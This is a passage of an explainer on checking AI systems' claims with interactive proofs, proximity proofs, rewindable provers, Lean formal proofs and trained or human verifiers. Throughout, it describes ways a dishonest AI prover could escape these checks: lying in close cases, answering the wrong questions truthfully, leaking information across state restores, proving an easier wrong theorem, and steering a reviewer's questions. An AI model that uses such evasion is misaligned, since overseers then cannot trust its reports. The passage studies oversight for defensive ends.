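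The guarantee disappears in close cases. If 4,990 complaints are justified, the system only has to lie about 11 others, and it passes 60 checks with probability 94 per cent. Prover-estimator debate has the opposite weakness, since it rejects honest provers whose arguments are unstable. With sampled checks, an honest prover always passes, but a dishonest one may pass too. The verifier cannot tell from the checks whether the case was close, so it needs some other reason to believe that it was not.

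### True answers to the wrong questions

In many tasks, later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a company's managers kept contradicting themselves about a merger. A person would first judge whether each of 10,000 emails is about the merger, then judge whether each relevant email conflicts with the next relevant one. The output is "yes" if most of these pairs conflict.

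A dishonest prover could fill its list with pairs that conflict but that this procedure would not compare. Every answer on the list would be true, so checking the answers with the judge would not expose the dishonesty. The verifier also has to check that the prover listed the pairs the procedure would compare.

This is fairly easy when the questions depend only on the input, as with the complaints. Working out the questions is then an ordinary computation, which the verifier can check with a doubly efficient proof such as GKR. Chen and colleagues combine this with a proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads a few entries of a long text and rejects, with high probability, any text far from every text supporting the claim. The text here is the full list of questions and answers, which the prover holds. The verifier asks the prover for a few entries, then checks the questions with GKR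 and the answers with the judge. If an entry passes, it almost certainly matches the true list. If the output is false, robustness means that the true list is far from any list that would support it, so the proof of proximity fails with high probability.

The emails are harder to check, because the verifier would need all the judgements about earlier emails to confirm that the 300th pair contains the right two. A second proof of proximity can show that the pair follows from some nearly correct list of relevant emails, but leaving one early email out of that list shifts every later pair by one. A prover that left out up to 500 emails could present any of several hundred pairs as the 300th, and it could choose among them after seeing which entries the verifier requests.

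To prevent this, the prover has to commit to each list at the start by sending a checksum, as in the protocols for long computations in a small memory. For lists of zeros and ones with at most one error, the checksum needs only two numbers, the sum of the answers and the sum of each answer times its position. If the true answers are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the checksum is (3, 8). Changing the first answer gives (2, 7), and changing the fourth gives (2, 4). A prover that sends (2, 7) can only use the list with the first answer changed. A checksum that allows for up to 500 errors needs 1,000 numbers.

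The verifier never sees the whole list, so it cannot compute the checksum. Each proof of proximity must therefore also show that the prover's list matches the checksum.

If the computation's questions come in d stages, each depending on the answers before it, the verifier asks the judge roughly d/ε questions. The verifier's own computing time still grows partly with the total number of questions, so this protocol saves more of the judge's time than of the computer's. A version with computational soundness removes this dependence on the total. The prover hashes the whole list, as in Kilian's argument, and the verifier checks 2/ε random entries with the judge. When ε is 5 per cent, the verifier checks 40 entries, and the probability that they all miss the false answers is at most 13 per cent. Repeating the check lowers this probability further.

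### A database written as a polynomial

Chen and colleagues also found a protocol that needs only one question to the oracle, even if the output depends on every answer. It requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial that both sides can evaluate at any number. A database can be extended to such a polynomial much as arithmetisation extends a formula.

Suppose the oracle squares numbers modulo 101, and a computation queries it on 3 and then 5. The prover encodes these queries as the polynomial 1 + 2X, which equals 3 at X = 1 and 5 at X = 2. The true answers, 9 and 25, are the values of its square, 1 + 4X + 4X², at the same points. A dishonest prover could give 26 as the second answer by replacing the square with 17X − 8, which equals 9 at X = 1 and 26 at X = 2.

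The prover commits to both polynomials and proves that the computation gives the claimed output with these questions and answers. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, only after this. The first polynomial gives 21, and the oracle's answer to 21 is 441, or 37 modulo 101. The false polynomial gives 162, or 61 modulo 101, so the verifier rejects. The true and false polynomials agree only at 1 and 78, so the verifier accepts this lie with probability 2/101.

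As with Shamir's protocol, a human judge cannot supply the polynomial's value at a random point. A database can, but the value generally depends on every entry, so whoever runs the database has to read all of it. Chen and colleagues present their protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

### Restoring the model between questions

A developer that runs a model on its own machines can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. Guan and colleagues use this in what they call rewindable interactive proofs. In outline, their protocol for robust computations works like this:

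1. The model carries out the computation and encodes a full record of it, including every answer from the oracle. It keeps this record instead of sending it.
2. The verifier saves the model's state.
3. For each place in the record that it wants to read, the verifier restores the saved state and asks about that place alone.
4. From these places, the verifier checks that the record describes a correct computation with the claimed output. It also asks the oracle about a random sample of the recorded answers.

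After a restore, the model has no trace of the other questions, so its replies are the same as if it had written the record down in advance.

Isolated provers serve the same purpose but are less efficient, because the second prover confirms only one of the first prover's answers. With 100 questions, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie can be as low as a hundredth of what it would be with a written record. Going back to a single prover avoids this loss. It also makes hashing unnecessary, so the protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

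The guarantee fails if the model can store anything outside the saved state. The restored model could use a note in a file or a message to another running copy to learn what the verifier has already asked. The oracle could also become such a channel. Guan and colleagues define it as a fixed function whose answers do not depend on earlier questions, but a live website might let a model leave a message for itself. As with two planners who have a hidden radio, the verifier may not be able to detect the leak from the answers alone. The verifier therefore has to control the machine that runs the model, and a customer who reaches the model over the internet does not have that control.

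### Seventy-six questions instead of 67 million

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with the kind of judge that Irving and colleagues used in their first debate experiment, a small neural network that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels. Each circuit ran the network on many random sets of six pixels from one image and output whether more than half of the network's guesses matched a given digit. The circuits had between 2^8 and 2^26 oracle gates, so they queried the network between 256 and about 67 million times.

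At every size, the verifier asked a median of about 76 questions, with a chance of error below 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. It needed so few because the circuits were very robust, with a median ε between 0.30 and 0.32. With ε = 0.05, the same error bound would take about 555 questions.

The protocol saved the verifier time only for circuits with more than about seven million gates. The verifier took nearly 7,000 times as long as running the circuit directly at 256 gates, and about an eighth as long at 67 million. The prover took about 60 times as long as running the circuit at the larger sizes. These figures understate the possible saving because the experimenters had computed the network's guesses in advance, so answering each question took only a table lookup. If a person had to answer, the number of questions would matter far more than the computing time.

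A second experiment used Flock, whose proofs about a hash function involve no oracle. Guan and colleagues replaced its hashed commitments with restored states, and their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. It took 10.6 seconds on the task that took Flock 19.8 seconds. Part of the gain comes from a weaker security target, because a live verifier sees every attempt and can accept an error probability of about 1 in 2^42.

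Guan and colleagues chose the 50 images because their smallest circuits were robust and gave the right digit, so the experiment does not show how common robustness is. They also point out that a verifier could estimate a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. The same is true of the complaints example. The prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, as with the emails, but the test circuits did neither.

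### Checking a conclusion without seeing the evidence

An employer may need to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights without seeing the medical records on which a physician would base that judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) asks whether a prover can establish such a conclusion without revealing anything else. Every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists, but the paper shows that this does not extend to all computations with an oracle, even if the verifier can run for much longer than the computation.

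The proof can be illustrated with a drug company that claims to have a molecule that passes every laboratory test. A dishonest company could pick a random molecule and send the messages that an honest company would send if that molecule had passed. The verifier can detect this only by testing the molecule, which requires knowing its structure. A protocol that catches the dishonest company therefore forces the honest one to reveal the structure of its molecule. The result also covers debate. Robustness does not solve the problem, because even one sampled question may contain the whole structure.

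Chiesa and colleagues get around this by having the oracle attach a digital signature to each answer. The prover then shows, in zero knowledge, that it holds signed answers that lead to the conclusion. This needs neither robustness nor an honest opponent, so it could also help where nothing is secret. But the physician has to answer every question that arises in the computation and sign each answer, so the method saves time for the employer but not for the physician.

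### Errors that people share

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would not mean much. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This works well against independent mistakes. If each person is wrong 20 per cent of the time, a majority of 15 people is wrong only about 0.4 per cent of the time. But if a clause is written to look harmless, all 15 may misread it for the same reason. Shared errors do no harm if they affect less than a fraction ε of the answers, because robustness does not require errors to be scattered. However, a bias towards confident, fluent writing could easily affect more than 5 per cent of the clauses in a contract, especially if an AI system wrote the contract after training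 that rewarded it for pleasing such judges. Spot checks would not detect the bias, because they compare the prover's answers with the judge's and can show only that the output follows from what people would say.

Repeating questions also does little against a prover that lies about a single clause. With 10,000 clauses and 15 people, there are 150,000 answers, and eight false ones are enough to reverse the majority on one clause. Sixty random checks would have about a 1 in 300 chance of finding any of the eight. A contract that fails because of one bad clause is therefore still not robust. Probabilistically checkable proofs spread a single error through a whole text, but they use polynomials that a human judge cannot evaluate.

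An honest AI prover could also fail the checks. In the theorems, it can consult the oracle as often as it needs, but in practice it would have to predict most of the human answers, because the protocol is meant to avoid collecting them all. A model that predicts 99 per cent of them correctly passes all 60 checks only 55 per cent of the time. The verifier could allow a few mismatches if it asked more questions. With 300 questions and up to eight mismatches allowed, that model would fail less than 1 per cent of the time, while a prover with 5 per cent false answers would pass less than 4 per cent of the time.

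Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough. Their protocols also require the verifier to have a description of the computation, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. An investigator could write one for the emails. If nobody knows how to break a task down into such questions, the verifier would have nothing to check the prover's list against. Chen and colleagues name this as another open problem.

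## Trained language models as provers, and machine-checked mathematics

An AI system's work is easiest to check when it is a mathematical proof in a formal language. A small program can read the whole proof and test every step without a conversation, a second AI system or human judgement. The proof is a certificate in the same sense as a seating plan. The program's result depends only on the text, so it does not matter whether a careful mathematician or an untrusted language model wrote the proof.

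### What Lean checks

A file for the proof assistant Lean contains a theorem and its proof. The writer may find the proof with elaborate search tools or an AI system, but the finished proof must consist of elementary steps. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The kernel therefore rejects an invalid proof even if the search tools contain mistakes, though those mistakes can keep a valid proof from passing.

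Lean also lets authors write "sorry" in place of a step they have not proved, so a finished proof must not contain the word. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten solutions by its model Astra to long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that they contained no "sorry".

The kernel uses no randomness, and its chance of accepting a false theorem is zero as long as the axioms are consistent, the kernel has no bugs and the computer runs it correctly. But it has to read every step, whereas the verifier of a probabilistically checkable proof reads only a few bits. Reading the proof has rarely been the obstacle, though. Until very recently the hard part was writing it, which John D. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) calls excruciatingly tedious, and AI systems have made that much easier.

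### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Lean doesn't check whether a formal theorem means what its author intended, as Lu and colleagues found in their work on MIP\* = RE. A perfect number, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, equals the sum of its divisors other than itself. Mathematicians have looked for an odd perfect number for centuries without finding one. Suppose a file's definition of a perfect number leaves out "other than itself". Every number above 1 is divisible by 1 and by itself, so its divisors add up to more than the number. No number above 1 is then perfect, and Lean will accept a proof of a few lines that there are no odd perfect numbers above 1.

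Every step of that proof is valid. A person can find the mistake in the definition by trying it on 6, but only if they read the definition and know what it should mean.

A language model that has to write both the formal statement and the proof can easily prove the wrong theorem, whether or not its training encourages deception. If the intended theorem is hard and a slightly different one is easy, a search for anything that Lean accepts will tend to find the easy one. The model can't make this substitution if people write the statement and fix it before the search starts.

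### The release of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to estimate two separated provers' best chance of winning a game in which each answer by one prover fits exactly one answer by the other.

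About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers have to follow the argument themselves or rely on the model's record.

That record matters for the informal proofs but not for the formal ones. A model's 400 correct Lean proofs are still correct if it failed on 3,600 other problems, since failed attempts don't make the kernel more likely to accept a false theorem. Human referees make mistakes, though, and if a referee misses the error in 1 per cent of wrong proofs and the model submits a thousand wrong ones, about ten will pass. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help readers judge the informal proofs.

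The first errors appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. It also reports that the company revised 14 others. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts. Lean rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign, so the invalid argument could not have passed as a formal proof.

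Experts had not read all 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals do not show that the error rate is very low. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend thought that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

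### Navier–Stokes, with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is whether a smooth flow can break down under these equations. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, with the fluid's speed growing without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write and verify the Lean version.

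The fluid in this proof starts at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a breakdown under such a force meets the prize's criteria. OpenAI says it has proved statement C of the official problem, which allows a force. A breakdown without a force would be a different and stronger theorem. Lean can verify a proof of either, but a person has to read the formal statement to tell which one a file proves.

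NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have learned little from its 166 pages. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the written paper does not correspond to the Lean proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but the Lean check is not evidence that the paper's argument is correct.

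In November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed a breakdown without an outside force. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) noted that their proof depends on a numerical certificate that was still unpublished. *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, also in Hindustan Times, reported that nobody outside the team had checked the claim at the time.

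On the same day, 20 November, Alpöge released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof, about 17 million lines long, with Anthropic's model Claude. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that a day later, two organisations behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Separate checkers then verified the proof, which guards against a bug in any one of them. Alpöge admits that he does not fully understand the proof, but he can pass the evidence on to others, which the verifier in the graph game cannot do.

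OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, another Millennium problem, gives outsiders much less to check. The company announced in October that its model had proved that the theory exists mathematically, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it. Nobody else can act as the verifier until the proof is public.

### Training a model to convince a fixed program

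Most questions people ask a language model don't call for a formal proof, and a model that answers well may still be unable to justify its answers. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed training models to do both. Their self-proving model gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. People write the verifier by hand, as for any interactive proof, and train only the prover.

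Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for which school arithmetic supplies a short proof. Suppose the numbers are 252 and 198 and the model answers 18. It also supplies the multipliers 4 and −5. The verifier then checks two things:

- 18 divides both numbers, since 252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18.
- The multipliers give 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1,008 − 990 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. A model that answers 9 passes the divisibility check but can't find integer multipliers that give 9, because every sum of integer multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. A model that answers 36 fails the divisibility check, because 36 does not divide 198.

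Soundness holds against every prover, so it doesn't depend on how the training went. Completeness is weaker than in an ordinary interactive proof. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that the model convinces the verifier only on average over a distribution of inputs. Suppose a model names the right divisor for 99 pairs in 100 but finds the multipliers for only 70. The verifier accepts those 70 answers, all correct, and rejects the other 29 correct answers along with the wrong one.

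The average can also mislead a user whose questions differ from those in the test. A model that succeeds on 95 per cent of random pairs of numbers below 10,000 may fail on nearly every pair of 50-digit numbers. Bellare and Goldreich's proofs of ability depend on the distribution in the same way. When a model has to convince a verifier, the user at least notices each failure, because the verifier rejects. A user who knows only that a model is right 99 per cent of the time cannot tell which answers are wrong.

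Because the verifier is a program, its verdict can also serve as a reward in training. The model can't earn this reward with a false answer, as it could with a human judge, but it can still learn to succeed only on inputs that appear often in training.

### Training the verifier as well

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the example of programming tasks whose descriptions rely on ordinary language and background knowledge. A powerful model writes code, and a weaker but trusted model has to decide whether the code does what the description asks. If people can't specify the check, the weaker model has to learn it from examples.

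In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues introduced the prover-verifier game, a method for training a prover and a verifier. The prover sees a problem and sends one message, then the verifier gives a verdict. Training rewards the verifier for being right and the prover for convincing it. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues used the same protocol to train language models over several rounds. Hammond and Adam-Day report that during training the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also found the trained prover's solutions easier to check, according to Zhang and colleagues.

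A single message limits the protocol to problems in NP, even with ideal players. Hammond and Adam-Day also showed that a stable outcome of this game need not be a sound proof system, and vice versa. They therefore designed a game with several rounds of messages and different rewards. They score a verifier by adding its error rate on the true claim it handles worst to its error rate on the false claim it handles worst. A verifier that rejects some true claim 10 per cent of the time and accepts some false one 20 per cent of the time, and does no worse on any other claim, scores 0.3. A verifier that decides by tossing a coin scores 1, as does one that accepts everything. A proof system counts as valid if its verifier scores below 1.

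The prover in this game gains whenever the verifier accepts, whether the claim is true or false. The verifier commits to its strategy first, and the prover then chooses its best response. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that, for any problem with a valid proof system, the players' strategies form such a system if and only if they are an approximate equilibrium of this game. The order matters because soundness must hold against every prover, and a verifier that does well against its current prover might fail against a better one.

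As in the classical theorems, the game works for every problem in PSPACE if the players are ideal and the rounds unlimited, and a version with two provers works for every problem in NEXP. However, training does not produce ideal players, and it presents two difficulties.

Training normally reduces a verifier's average error, which can be low even when its worst-case error is high. If a verifier wrongly accepts one faulty program in a thousand, its average error on faulty programs is 0.1 per cent, but a prover that has found that program can submit it every time. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which a low error on enough examples implies a low worst-case error, but they acknowledge that these conditions do not always hold. They also consider adding a third player that searches for the inputs on which the verifier does worst, which helps only if that player searches well.

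The other difficulty is finding the equilibrium. The verifier should anticipate the prover's best response to each strategy it might adopt, but ordinary training adjusts both players step by step. A standard remedy is to let one player learn much faster than the other, so that the faster player stays close to its best response as the slower one changes.

Hammond and Adam-Day tested their protocols on a small version of the graph-matching problem and on code validation with language models. Such experiments measure how well a verifier performs against the provers tested. If a trained verifier rejects all of 1,000 false claims, the rate at which it accepts false claims of that kind is below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This figure does not carry over to a prover trained differently, or to the same prover after more training. The error bound for the sum-check protocol, by contrast,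 holds for any prover.

### A small model questions a larger one

Users often can't train the prover or the verifier. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested whether questioning alone can separate right answers from wrong ones when neither model is trained further. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five short claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the claim it finds least convincing. If challenged, the prover defends that claim or changes its answer. If there is no verdict after 12 turns, the attempt counts as a rejection.

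The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. All other answers go to a person or a stronger model. Sedoc and colleagues do not claim soundness or completeness, because no theorem limits the mistakes either model can make. They measure how many questions the system reports an answer to and how many of those answers are right.

Their main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, the system reported answers to 77 per cent of the questions, and 84.2 per cent of those answers were right. Accuracy on the remaining questions was about 30 percentage points lower. Out of 100 questions, the user would receive about 65 right answers and 12 wrong ones.

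GPT-5.4 with its smaller version as verifier was much more selective. It reported answers to only 43 per cent of the questions, and 97.6 per cent of those answers were right. Out of every 100 questions, then, it reported about one wrong answer. But the prover was also right on about 63 per cent of the 57 questions left unreported, so the system withheld some 36 correct answers. Strictness also led to correct answers being withheld in the greatest-common-divisor example, but here a few wrong answers still got through.

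On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, the method failed for weaker pairs of models. Accepted answers were sometimes no more accurate than rejected ones, or even less so. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to verifiers that know too little about the subject. A verifier that can't recognise a false claim about, say, an obscure chemical reaction has no reason to challenge it, and may challenge a true claim that sounds odd.

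More rounds would not necessarily help. Repetition works in the graph game because each round uses a new coin flip, but a verifier that starts without the relevant fact will still lack it in later rounds.

### A person asks the questions

Zhang and the same two colleagues later worked out what would make such questioning reliable when the verifier is a person. The person reviews one fixed claim and asks for details to check. Each passed check adds evidence. The person accepts once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects if a check fails or the allowed rounds run out.

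The theory covers only claims that are definitely true or false. Human judgement defines the right answer in the protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues, but in this theory the person checking a claim can be wrong. Each application therefore has to supply an upper bound on the chance that a check passes a false claim, and another on the chance that the person carries out the check incorrectly. From these bounds, Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on the probability of ever accepting a false claim, whatever the model does. If enough rounds are available, a true claim passes with a probability of at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly.

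Suppose an organiser checks a conference schedule by comparing randomly chosen requirements with the records, and 10 per cent of the requirements conflict with them. Each check has a 90 per cent chance of missing the conflicts, so 29 checks bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5 per cent. But if the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 1 per cent of checks, a perfect schedule passes all 29 only 75 per cent of the time. With five checks, a perfect schedule would pass 95 per cent of the time, but the bad one would pass 59 per cent of the time.

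Random checks are a poor way to find a single conflict among 200 requirements, as they were for finding the one bad clause in the contract. Questioning therefore saves work only if errors are widespread or one check can reveal an error wherever it occurs.

Freivalds' test for matrix products has the latter property. Suppose a model multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the one with rows (2, 0) and (1, 2), and gives a product with rows (4, 4) and (10, 9), where the 9 should be 8. The person tosses a coin for each column, and both come up 1. Adding the two columns of the second matrix gives (2, 3), and multiplying the first matrix by that gives (8, 18). Adding the two columns of the claimed product gives (8, 19), which reveals the error. If the second coin had come up 0, the check would have left out the column containing the error, and the product would have passed.

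A wrong product passes each check at most half the time, so it passes five correctly executed checks with a probability of at most 1/32. For 100-by-100 matrices, the usual method takes a million multiplications, while each check takes at most 30,000. Zhang and colleagues found, in an example of this kind with assumed figures for mental effort, that five checks could meet both error targets but multiplying directly with the same effort could not.

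Follow-up questions carry another risk. The model's answers influence what the person asks next, so a dishonest model could steer the conversation towards the parts of its argument that hold up. Zhang and colleagues allow follow-up questions if each round also has a fixed chance of using a standard check, such as a random requirement. If the organiser tosses a coin each round to choose between the two, half of the protection remains whatever the model says.

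The theory depends on the person checking being reliable, which it can't ensure. It treats the chance of a correct check as depending on the person's effort, their expertise and the difficulty of the check, and it limits the number of rounds to allow for fatigue. In the experiments, a second language model, rather than a person, played the verifier on questions from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. As in the earlier study, accepted answers were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. However, the verifier rejected most answers when the prover was instructed to defend a wrong one.

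Studies of people give mixed evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. In a 2024 fact-checking study, a language model's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing errors. Breaking an argument into smaller pieces makes checking easier only if a person can tell whether a piece is right by looking at that piece alone.

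### What is proved and what is measured

The three kinds of verifier differ in which part of their reliability rests on a proof:

| Verifier | Proved | Only measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | No prover can get a false formal claim accepted, except with a stated probability | How often the model finds a proof, and whether the formal claim is the intended one |
| Trained model | Soundness of an ideal equilibrium, which training may not reach | Errors against the provers and questions in the test |
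| Person | A limit on the total error, if the limits for each check are right | How often the person carries out a check correctly |

The differences grow when a prover can try many times. Suppose a trained verifier accepts one false answer in 10,000. A model that generates a million false answers will find about a hundred that pass, and if training rewards acceptance, it will learn to produce more like them. Against a fixed protocol with an error of 1 in 2^128, a million attempts still have a negligible chance of success. A human checker may get tired and make more errors as the attempts continue.

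People can reduce their own work by giving the long part of a check to a fixed program. In the check of the Riemann proof, programs handled the 17 million lines, and people had only to judge whether Mathlib's short statement, with the definitions behind it, expresses the Riemann hypothesis. This works because mathematicians agree on what the hypothesis means. For the contract or the programming task, writing the right statement may be as hard as judging the answer.
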